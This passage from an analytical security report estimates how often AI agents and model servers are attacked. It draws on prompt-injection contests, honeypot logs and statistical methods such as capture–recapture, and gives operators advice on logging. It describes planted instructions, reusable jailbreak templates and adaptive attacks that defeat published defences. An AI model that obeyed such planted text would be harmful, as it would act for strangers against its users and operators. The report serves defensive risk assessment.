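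Participants also knew far more than a stranger normally would. They could read the conversation that preceded their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message, and say the rates are not real-world attack frequencies.

They add that low rates still matter for an agent that processes thousands of outside inputs a day. How much they matter depends on how many of those inputs are attacks. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 web pages a day and follows 0.5% of the planted instructions it meets. If every page carried one, it would follow 25 a day. If 8 pages per million carried one, the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, it would follow one about every 14 years. An agent that reads incoming email could follow them much more often, but nobody has published a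 comparable rate for email.

Skill varies widely even among people who enter contests. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day event with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

AI companies often test new models with a fixed set of attacks because this is cheap and easy to repeat. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 11 openly downloadable models this way. Each test planted the same kind of message in something the agent had to read, such as an email. With no special defence, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 43% on one set of tasks and 0% to 45% on another. When the company added a short policy telling the agent to ignore instructions in outside text,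 no model exceeded 5.2% on the first set or 11.6% on the second.

Some models never followed the message in 949 attempts. This is good evidence that, for this message and these tasks, the true rate at which they follow it is below about 0.3%. Reflection AI warns that the result does not mean these models would never fail against other attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Two of the defences worked by changing the wording or layout of the agent's prompt. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied Reflection AI's planted message, succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95%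 of the time. Most of the other defences also failed more than 90% of the time against attacks adapted to them.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence counted as beaten if any one participant got through, so the contest was a much harder test than an agent faces from one attacker a month.

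The automated attacks had advantages too. When the defence was a filter, the search had access to the filter's confidence score, which few operators would show a stranger. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, to test whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A defence that made attacks 100 times more expensive could still count as a failure, although it might stop most attacks made for profit.

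Fixed tests may be closer to the typical instruction planted on the web, since most of those instructions are copies too. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. But a good result against a copied message does not show that a defense would stop someone who rewrites the message after each failure.

### The charge that research assumes the wrong attacker

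Complaints that research assumes unrealistic attackers predate AI agents. For years, much of the research on attacking machine learning relied on gradients, which measure how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Someone with a copy of the model can use gradients to find small changes to the input that fool it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use much simpler methods.

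Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% experimented on real systems, and more than a quarter did not mention economics. In slides from 2023, the researchers add that just three papers gave an attack or defence a cost in dollars, and that none of the cost measurements included human labour.

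Evidence about real attackers came from a security company's commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted websites. Two researchers looked through about half of them until they had 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to evade the detector. The tricks were simple, and none appeared to require computing gradients. They included blurring a logo (23 pages), cropping (20) and leaving out the company's name (16).

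This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent. The sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page designed well enough for the detector to confidently classify it as safe. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

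Later papers have repeated the claim more often than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to avoid intrusion detection, but its source is earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) instead reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS. Academics had staged some of them without malice, and others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

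For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do to their systems. About 37% said outsiders could not query the model at all. Roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% allowed any number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by 8 of the 11 attack methods in one survey of the literature.

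The mismatch was similar for poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. Most papers assumed the attacker controlled 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often overstates what attackers can do. They do not dismiss any of the six kinds of attack they considered, because each was possible against some of the systems. Their survey did not measure which attacks outsiders had tried.

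Real services can also be harder to attack than researchers' copies of them. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported fooling image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. It argues that such attacks work less well on commercial cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks.

### How far the charge applies to agents

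The charge about gradients, taken literally, is much weaker now because contestants attack agents mainly by writing text. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend other methods. One well-known gradient method tries 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries to produce a short piece of text. Only about 17% of respondents in Grosse and colleagues' survey allowed outsiders more than 100,000 queries.

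Another part of the criticism still applies. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that a model is only one component of a system, and give Facebook's spam defences as an example. The system checks first for automation, then for fake accounts, then for suspicious patterns of activity. It examines the content itself last, and this is the step that research papers usually attack. A blocked spammer often cannot tell which layer was responsible, whereas participants in an agent contest get quick feedback and can send hundreds of attempts without losing their accounts.

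Contests that target the model also leave out the server. They offer no prize for finding the file that holds the model keys, although intruders on decoys repeatedly looked for such files.

The number of queries can also be a poor measure of an attack's cost. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams achieved perfect scores. The winning team of two people used 320 queries and made its last submission after 42 days. The third-placed entrant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but finished in 12 days. A criminal who had to pay for the labour would probably prefer the third-placed entrant's method.

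### Reasons to plan for a stronger attacker

A log of old attacks is a poor test of a new defence because some attackers will change their methods once it is in place. Such changes can greatly raise the attack success rate, as they did for the two prompt-based defences, where it went from 1% to more than 95%. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers may reasonably study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to treating such an attacker as a practical priority without considering costs.

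An attacker without gradients may still find the same weakness, but more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that a real attacker could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. This would take more attempts, so limiting queries would help, but it would not remove the weakness.

A skilled attacker's methods can also spread quickly. In the 2026 contest, one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Anyone with that template could have reused it with small changes. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The contest's $40,000 prize pool comes to less than $5 per successful attack, so such templates may be cheap to produce, although some people presumably entered for fun or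 reputation.

Published attacks also help defenders, which is probably one reason forum members complained about jailbreaks that soon stopped working. An attack template is most dangerous when its author sells it quietly to a few customers, or when the operators of vulnerable agents are slow to update. Automated attackers could make published templates unnecessary by adapting an attack to each target.

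Rare attackers may also account for most of the losses. Suppose 1,000 amateurs attack a shop's agent each year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and a success costs the shop $100. The expected loss is $100 a year. If a capable thief attacks once in ten years, succeeds half the time and takes $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. Almost all of the shop's expected loss would then come from a thief who might not appear in its logs.

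This argument depends on its estimate of how often the thief attacks. If the thief attacked once in 10,000 years, the expected loss would be $50, less than the expected loss from the amateurs. Large losses also don't always require much skill, as the Instagram thefts through Meta's support assistant showed.

Perhaps attackers use simple methods because those methods still work. The phishing tricks that fooled the commercial detector were decades old, and work-averse attackers keep using an old exploit as long as it works. If operators put passwords on all their model servers, some thieves would learn harder methods.

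Others would give up, because the next-easiest attack might not be worth the effort. There is some evidence of this in the forums, where Hughes and colleagues saw no general move to sophisticated jailbreaks when simple ones failed. Observed attacks are therefore a reasonable guide to what attackers will do next month, but a poor one after a major improvement in defences. An operator could learn more by recording what the same groups of attackers try before and after a fix.

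### Common assumptions compared with observation

| Attacker's | Common assumption | What observation shows | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model, the defence or the whole conversation | Intruders on decoys often ask which model is running, and most planted text is generic | Firm for mass attackers, unknown for those who study one company |
| Budget | Ample computing power and thousands of attempts | Attackers reuse cheap tools, and one spent about $5,000 on AI to attack 1,200 shops | Fairly firm, but AI is lowering costs quickly |
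| Persistence | Keeps adapting until something works | Most people who posted jailbreaks did so once, while a few kept going for months | Firm that persistence is uneven, weak on how much harm the persistent few do |
| Aim | Make the model break a rule | Server intruders want keys and computing power, site owners want to keep bots out, and many chat users are curious | Firm for servers and public web pages, weaker for chat |
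| Access | Talks to the model or plants text for it | Thieves also use open servers and stolen tokens, without having to fool a model | Firm that this happens, weak on its share of losses |

The first three rows suggest that research usually assumes a more capable attacker than most agents face. The last two rows matter more to an operator, because overestimating attackers' skill may waste money, but expecting only malicious prompts may lead an operator to leave a model gateway open to the internet.

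There is least evidence about attackers who choose one company and prepare carefully, because decoys, web scans and incident databases would all tend to miss them. Their absence from the observations would be expected whether they were rare or just discreet.

### Three uses of a threat model

Much of the disagreement comes from using one threat model for different purposes. When designers decide what an agent may do, they need to know what a capable attacker could achieve and how bad it would be. They don't need to know how often attacks happen, because an agent that cannot send money abroad can't be tricked into doing so, however often attackers try. Every model failed in the 2025 contest, so it is sensible to assume that an agent will sometimes obey a stranger and to limit what it can do when that happens.

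An operator dividing a security budget has to compare risks, because money spent on one is not available for another. Apruzzese and colleagues propose judging how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's likely gain with the attacker's cost, then combining likelihood with damage and weighing the result against the cost of the defence. An operator needs only relative attack rates to rank two defences that cost the same. For example, if attacks on the gateway and attacks in the chat window succeed equally often and do equal damage, the operator can rank the defences by knowing that one kind of attack is ten times as common. Deciding how much to spend in total requires absolute rates.

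A forecast of losses, such as an insurer might make, needs absolute base rates from the start. For one kind of attack,

expected loss = r × E × p × D

where r and E are the base rate and exposure as before, p is the chance that an attack succeeds and D is the average damage from a success. Contests can help to estimate p, but only for attackers like the contestants.

Combining the attempt rate r from one group with the success rate p from another can produce badly wrong estimates. Applying the 5.7% success rate for conversational attacks in the 2025 contest to the 508 jailbreak attempts on GOV.UK Chat would predict about 29 successes, but the Government Digital Service reported none. It may have missed some, and the two systems had different safeguards. The contestants were also competing for prizes and made an average of about 900 attempts each, more than all GOV.UK Chat users combined.

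## Turning counts into attacker numbers and base rates

A count of attacks does not by itself give the number of attackers or a base rate, because some attackers never show up in the data, detectors make mistakes, and a few senders may produce most of the traffic. Standard statistical methods can correct for these problems, or at least show how large they are. The counts below come from the cited studies, but the estimates calculated from them are new, except the few credited to a study by name.

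### How many addresses the decoys missed

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), which borrows the method for another purpose, explains how it works. The biologists catch and tag n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂ animals, of which m have tags. If every animal is equally likely to end up in a catch, the tagged share of the second catch should roughly match the tagged share of the whole population, N. So m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, which gives the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

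N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Thomas, Clayton and Beresford applied the method to decoys in *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks*. Their slides, *1000 days of UDP* (2017), give a simple example in which one sample contains 160 attacks, another contains 200, and 80 attacks are in both, so the estimated total is 400, plus or minus 62.

The decoy model servers that Elzer and colleagues ran can be treated the same way, with the two types of decoy as the two catches. The low-interaction decoys saw 1,799 source addresses and the medium-interaction ones saw 1,859. There were 2,793 different addresses in all, so 865 must have reached both types. The formula gives

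N ≈ 1,799 × 1,859 / 865 ≈ 3,870

On this estimate, about 1,070 active addresses never reached any of the four decoys. The usual margin for random error is about 140 either way, but the assumption that every address is equally likely to turn up is a much bigger source of error.

Some addresses are much busier than others, and the busy ones are more likely to appear in both samples. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. In a population of 10,000 addresses, for example, 1,000 busy ones might each have a 90% chance of reaching a given type of decoy, and 9,000 quiet ones a 5% chance. On average, 1,350 addresses would reach each type, and about 833 would reach both. The formula would then give about 2,190, less than a quarter of the true number.

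The decoys' locations probably have the same effect. Each location had one decoy of each type, so a scanner that searched only the cloud network could still find both types. Thomas and colleagues faced this problem with 16 of their decoys at neighbouring internet addresses. A scanner that works through addresses in order finds all 16 or none, so the researchers did not treat them as fully independent.

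The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that tolerates uneven activity. It relies on the addresses seen least often, because they are the most like the ones nobody saw. If t decoys saw S addresses, of which f₁ reached exactly one decoy and f₂ reached exactly two, then

N ≥ S + ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

The shares and totals that Elzer and colleagues report imply that 1,826 addresses reached only one decoy, 541 reached two, 195 reached three and 231 reached all four. The formula gives a minimum of about 5,100 addresses, so the decoys may have missed nearly half of them.

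### From addresses to actors

When attackers change addresses, both estimates shift in the opposite direction. An attacker who visits two decoys, each from a different address, looks like two visitors who each came once.

*Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of infected machines on internet providers' networks, cites earlier research showing that addresses become a less accurate stand-in for machines over periods longer than 24 hours. The study therefore compares daily averages, whereas Elzer and colleagues' total covers 84 days. Counting addresses can also miss machines, because devices behind a home router usually share one public address.

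*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked two botnets, which are networks of infected devices under someone else's control, for eight months. It recorded 881,616 addresses for one and 919,518 for the other, but the botnets averaged only about 14,300 and 17,100 devices a day. The totals are 62 and 54 times the daily averages. Address changes account for only part of that difference, because devices also join and leave a botnet over time.

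One actor can use many machines, so even a perfect count of machines would not give the number of actors. In November 2026, GreyNoise described an intruder who used 99 addresses, all of them either exits of a commercial VPN (a service that hides its customers' own addresses) or security devices the intruder had already hacked. If visitors to the Ollama decoys used ten addresses each on average, 5,100 addresses would mean about 510 actors. At 50 addresses each, there would be about 100. The decoy data cannot show which average is closer, and in either case some of the actors would be harmless scanning services.

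No formula can estimate how many attackers avoid decoys altogether. To study attacks that flood a victim with traffic bounced off other people's servers, Thomas and colleagues ran decoys that posed as such servers. Using capture–recapture, they estimated that the decoys detected between 85.1% and 96.6% of these attacks.

Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-driven View on Methods to Detect Reflective Amplification DDoS Attacks Using Honeypots*, later checked the same Cambridge network against the records of a company that protects customers from such floods. Over three months from November 2021, large decoy networks detected at most 11% of the attacks the company recorded. Nawrocki and colleagues conclude that many attackers never interact with decoys, though attackers may have changed their habits since the first study, and the company's customers may attract unusual attackers.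 They also warn against the common argument that a decoy network captures all attacks once adding decoys reveals no new ones.

AI attackers could make this worse. Pasquini and colleagues cite work in which attack agents skip machines they suspect are decoys. An agent that always did so would have no chance of capture, so neither formula above would include it in its estimate.

### Rates from waiting times

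Waiting times avoid some of these problems because they do not require a count of attackers. Sugue reports median waits for AWS's AI decoys of 107 minutes in 2026 and 19.5 hours in 2024. These correspond to about 9 and 0.9 exploits a day if exploits arrive independently and at a steady rate, though neither assumption holds very well.

The waiting time is closer to a measure of how often attackers visit than of how many attempts they make, because attackers often send several attempts at once and the wait measures only how soon the first one arrives. If every arrival were a burst of ten attempts, 9 arrivals a day would mean 90 attempts. AWS's other figures provide a rough check. Its AI decoys recorded about 67,000 attempts a day in the third quarter of 2026. If each decoy received 9 attempts a day, AWS would need about 7,200 of them to reach that total. If it had only 1,000, each would have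 received 67 attempts a day, or about seven per arrival.

The rate also changes over time. A diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center describes a scanner, probably a botnet, that rotated its addresses and alternated between bursts of activity and idle periods. ChatGPT produced this interpretation of the logs, and the entry's author checked it against other sources. A decoy that goes online during an idle period will go longer before its first probe than one that goes online a day later, even if both have the same long-term rate.

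The wait includes the time attackers need to find the decoy. If they took 60 of the 107 minutes to find it, the median wait after that would be 47 minutes, or about 21 arrivals a day. But attackers may lose interest. In Elzer and colleagues' data, addresses that returned to a decoy did so over an average of six to eight days, so traffic after the first few weeks depends on newcomers.

Decoys also receive exploits at different rates. Suppose half of them receive 20 exploits a day and the other half receive one every two days. The average is about 10 a day, and the median wait of about three and a quarter hours would imply about 5 a day, but no decoy has a rate close to either figure.

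An operator estimating the attack rate across several servers should include the ones that nobody has attacked yet. If attackers reach six out of ten new servers after a combined wait of 30 hours, and the other four each go 24 hours without an attack, the rate is 6 first attacks in 126 server-hours, or about 1.1 per server per day. Leaving out the four servers without an attack would raise the estimate to 4.8.

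### When a few senders produce most of the traffic

If requests arrived independently at the same steady rate on every decoy, the totals would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. Elzer and colleagues' four decoys received an average of 72,722 requests each, which would give a standard deviation of about 270. The actual standard deviation is about 59,000. This excess variation is called overdispersion. Some of it comes from differences in the decoys' design and location, but a few heavy senders account for much of it.

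Requests to download a model show the problem on a smaller scale. The low-interaction decoy in the cloud received 144 such requests from 29 addresses, while the medium-interaction decoy in the same data centre received 3,593 from 32 addresses. The second decoy was more convincing, which may have encouraged some visitors to send more requests. Still, a study with only the first decoy would have reported about one twenty-fifth as many download requests as a study with only the second, from about the same number of addresses.

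One way to measure concentration is to square each sender's share of the traffic, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. For 20 equally active senders, the result is 20. One of the 2,793 addresses that contacted Elzer and colleagues' decoys sent 22% of all requests, which alone keeps the result below 21. For estimating how much traffic a fifth decoy would receive, the 290,887 requests therefore provide about as much information as 20 equally active senders would.

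Zenity reports nearly 600 attack requests from eight addresses against decoys of the model gateway LiteLLM over six weeks. A second campaign made almost 3,000 attempts from just over 20 addresses. The first campaign provides at most eight independent observations, rather than 600, for estimating how often attackers find such a gateway.

A rise in attack counts may not mean a similar rise in attackers. According to *MSSQL Attacks Skyrocket as Overall Threat Activity Jumps Nearly 50%*, a newsletter post, recorded attack events of all kinds rose from about 110 million in October 2025 to 163 million in November, but the number of attacking machines rose by only 1.4%, from 156,550 to 158,705. The extra traffic probably came from mostly the same machines attacking more often.

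Counting sources instead of requests gives more stable results. The busiest of Elzer and colleagues' decoys received 7.6 times as many requests as the quietest, but the highest address count at any decoy was only twice the lowest. An analyst who needs a request rate can test how stable it is by repeatedly resampling whole sources with replacement and recalculating the rate each time. If the rate jumps whenever the sample includes the heaviest sender, the average is a poor forecast.

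### What it means to have seen no attacks

An operator whose logs contain no attacks can still put an upper limit on the rate. If the chance of an attack in each conversation is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 conversations with no detected attacks, an operator can be about 95% confident that the attack rate is below 3 in 10,000. This assumes that the detector catches every attack. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. The conversations also have to be reasonably independent. If all 10,000 took place in one quiet week, the operator can infer little from them about the chance that someone will post a working jailbreak for the agent next month.

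*What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) describes three kinds of decoy MCP server: one open to anyone, one that required a key, and one that posed as a developer's machine with a key left in plain view. None received an attack specific to MCP. If the decoys had run for a combined 90 days, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such attacks at about one per decoy-month.

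GreyNoise argued that the quiet result was useful because it gave defenders a baseline for noticing the first real change. By the end of January 2026, Techzine reports, a campaign against MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic that Pillar recorded. Pillar used different decoys, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the limit calculated from a run of zeros applies only to the period when the decoys were running, and in a new field it may not hold for even three months.

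### False alarms when attackers are rare

Reworr and Volkov found 8 possible AI agents in 8,130,731 attempts on their decoy. When the thing a detector looks for is this rare, a very small false-alarm rate can outweigh the real cases. Let π be the true share of attempts that come from AI agents, s the chance that the detector flags an agent, and f the chance that it flags something else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged attempt really comes from an agent is

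P(agent | flag) = s × π / (s × π + f × (1 − π))

Suppose one attempt in a million comes from an agent and the detector never misses one. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would then produce about 813 false flags alongside the 8 real ones, so only about 1% of the flags would be correct.

Palisade's decoy must have done much better than that, since it raised only eight flags in total. Its false-alarm rate was probably no more than one or two per million attempts. Even so, a rate of 0.5 per million would account for four of the eight flags, and 0.9 per million for about seven. Reworr and Volkov suspected that one slow visitor was a person who played along. By the rule of three, showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per million attempts would require about three million attempts known to come from people or ordinary scripts, with no flags. Reworr and Volkov tested their method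 on a much smaller scale before putting the decoy online.

Missed agents, by contrast, make the figure too low. If seven of the flags were correct and the decoy caught one agent in ten, about 70 agents visited.

The denominator is also a problem, because this rate divides 8 visitors by 8.1 million attempts, and a password-guessing program may make many attempts per visit. If visits averaged 1,000 attempts each, there would have been only about 8,100 visits, and possible agents would account for about one visit in 1,000 rather than one attempt in a million.

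The same detector would be much more reliable where agents are common. If 5% of the visitors to a decoy MCP server were AI agents, and a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 of the other visitors, about 98% of the visitors it flagged would be agents.

Another approach is to identify attackers by their software instead of their behaviour. In November 2026 Shadowserver found around 4,200 internet-accessible installations of AI attack frameworks (packages that let AI agents carry out attacks). Between 9 and 23 November, its decoys received more than 10,000 events from just over 80 addresses running these frameworks. This method doesn't depend on tricking an agent, but it misses operators who hide their installations. An address running a framework may also send ordinary scans. Some of the frameworks are for authorised security testing, so the number of addresses is not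 a count of criminals.

### From exposure to harm

An estimate of harm multiplies several uncertain numbers. For planted instructions, the number of hostile instructions that an agent obeys is roughly

pages read × share with planted instructions × share that are hostile × compliance

Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about 8 pages per million, and compliance in their tests ranged from 0.2% to 8%. An agent that read a million random pages would therefore obey 0.02 to 0.6 planted instructions on average. Most of these would only spoil a summary or turn the agent away.

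At most 12% of the pages asked for something that would count as an attack on the agent's user. At the average compliance rate of 1.6%, the agent would obey about 0.015 hostile instructions per million pages, or one per 65 million pages. An agent that reads 5,000 pages a day would obey one about every 36 years.

The next table starts from this estimate and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Hostile instructions obeyed per million pages | Highest divided by lowest |
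|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with planted instructions | 8 to 10,000 per million | 0.015 to 19 | 1,250 |
| Share that are hostile | 0.1% to 12% | 0.0001 to 0.015 | 120 |
| Compliance | 0.2% to 8% | 0.002 to 0.08 | 40 |

The upper figure in the first row is for an agent that reads a forum where 1% of posts contain planted instructions, a tenth of the share that Keane reported for Moltbook. The lower figure in the second row counts only attempts at data theft.

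What the agent reads matters most by far. Participants in the 2025 attack contest succeeded with planted instructions in 27% of sessions, but using that as the top of the compliance range would raise the ratio in the last row only to about 135. An operator would therefore learn more from sampling the pages and emails its agent reads than from measuring compliance more precisely. The damage per success could vary even more than the first row, from a useless summary to an emptied bank account, but it depends on what the operator lets the agent do.

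A chain of estimates for the server route can start from sources instead of pages. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy MCP server that OffSeq summarises, and intruders later tried to use three stolen credentials. With so few cases, chance alone could put the rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 1,000 sources, and the range should be wider if one actor used all three credentials.

### Attackers who respond to defences

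Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the inputs are correlated. Suppose 99% of the planted instructions an agent encounters are crude, and each has a 1% chance of working and does $10 of damage if it works. The other 1% come from a skilled thief, and each has a 30% chance of working and does $10,000 of damage if it works. The average chance of success is 1.29% and the average damage is about $110, so multiplying them gives an expected loss of $1.42 per instruction. The correct figure is about $30, because the instructions most likely to work also do the most damage.

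The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised this problem in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), which criticises a formula used in the United States to set priorities for protection against terrorism. His more basic objection is that an intelligent attacker considers the defences before choosing what to do. Threat therefore depends on how vulnerable and valuable the target is, and it changes when the defender acts, so an analyst cannot first estimate it as a fixed probability and then multiply it by the other two terms.

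Suppose a shop that sees 90 attacks a month on its model gateway and 10 in its chat window takes the gateway off the public internet. The shop could expect 10 attacks the next month if the chat window's attack rate stayed the same, but 55 if half of the gateway attackers moved to the chat window. Most key thieves would probably try another company's gateway instead, because a chat window has nothing they want. The shop would then be safer, but the total number of attacks on shops might hardly change.

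Attackers also appear to adapt to decoys. AWS writes that they know about systems like its decoy network and change their techniques frequently.

Cox's objection is strongest for an attacker who studies a single company and weaker for mass attacks. A program that tries every internet address does not adjust to what one operator did last week, so over a few weeks that operator can estimate the rate of its visits reasonably well from past counts. Over a longer period, the attackers who run such programs respond to what most operators do, such as installing an update or setting passwords.

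Because attackers change, an operator can use a range of scenarios instead of a single rate. Suppose a cap on model spending costs $100 a year to maintain and would save $5,000 each time somebody steals a key. It pays for itself if a theft happens more than once every 50 years. If the operator's scenarios run from one theft every two years to one every 20, the cap is worthwhile in all of them, so the operator doesn't need to settle on one rate. When the answer differs between scenarios, the operator at least knows which uncertainty matters to the decision.

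A game-theoretic model replaces the attack rate with the attacker's choice. Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence with the best result. Imagine a fraudster who gains $50 from a false refund claim that nobody checks, and loses $200 worth of accounts and deposits if staff catch it. If staff check a share q of claims, the fraudster expects to make

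50 × (1 − q) − 200 × q

This is positive only when q is below 20%. Checking slightly more than one claim in five should stop a fraudster who calculates this way, however many false claims there were last year. Outsiders rarely know an attacker's gains and costs, which limits such models. The models are also of little use for predicting what a bored customer who isn't trying to make money will do.

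A simpler remedy is to update the estimate often and give old data less weight. An operator could halve the weight of all earlier attacks and exposure at the start of each month. Suppose attacks had run at 2 a month for three years and then jumped to 20. After one month at the new level, a plain average would be about 2.5 a month, while the weighted estimate would be 11. After three months, the weighted estimate would be nearly 18. The weighted estimate is noisier, because it in effect uses only about two months of data. It also adjusts only after attackers change their behavior, so operators cannot use it to anticipate a new method.

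### What an operator should log

Operators usually log suspicious events, but an estimate of their own base rates also requires records of ordinary activity.

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Conversations, server-days and items read, including those without attacks | They are the exposure for each route |
| The origin of each item the agent reads, such as a known website, a forum or an incoming email | Rates of planted instructions differ widely by source |
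| The time, source address, account and client software of each suspected attack | These help to group requests into campaigns and reveal heavy senders |
| The rule or detector version that flagged it | A new detector can look like a new wave of attacks |
| What the agent did and what limited the damage | The chance of success and the loss need separate estimates |
| The dates of changes to models, permissions and defences | They make before-and-after comparisons possible |

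The operator should also have people read a random sample of the conversations the detector did not flag. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 100,000 conversations, and staff decide that 120 of the 200 are real attacks. They then read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find two more attacks. At that rate, the detector would have missed about 200 attacks, for a total of about 320, or one in about 310 conversations. Because this estimate is based on only two missed attacks, the actual number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 720. A larger sample would narrow the range.

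Capture–recapture is a check that takes less work if the operator has two separate ways to find attacks. Suppose the detector finds the same 120, complaints and staff reports reveal 60, and 40 are on both lists. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is then 180. This is lower than the random sample's 320 because both methods tend to find the obvious attacks, just as busy scanners tend to reach both types of decoy. The random sample is more reliable when the two checks disagree like this.

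These logs contain customers' conversations and addresses, so operators should limit who can read them and how long they are kept. Elzer and colleagues replaced the source addresses with pseudonyms before releasing their data. An operator can do the same and still recognise a returning visitor.
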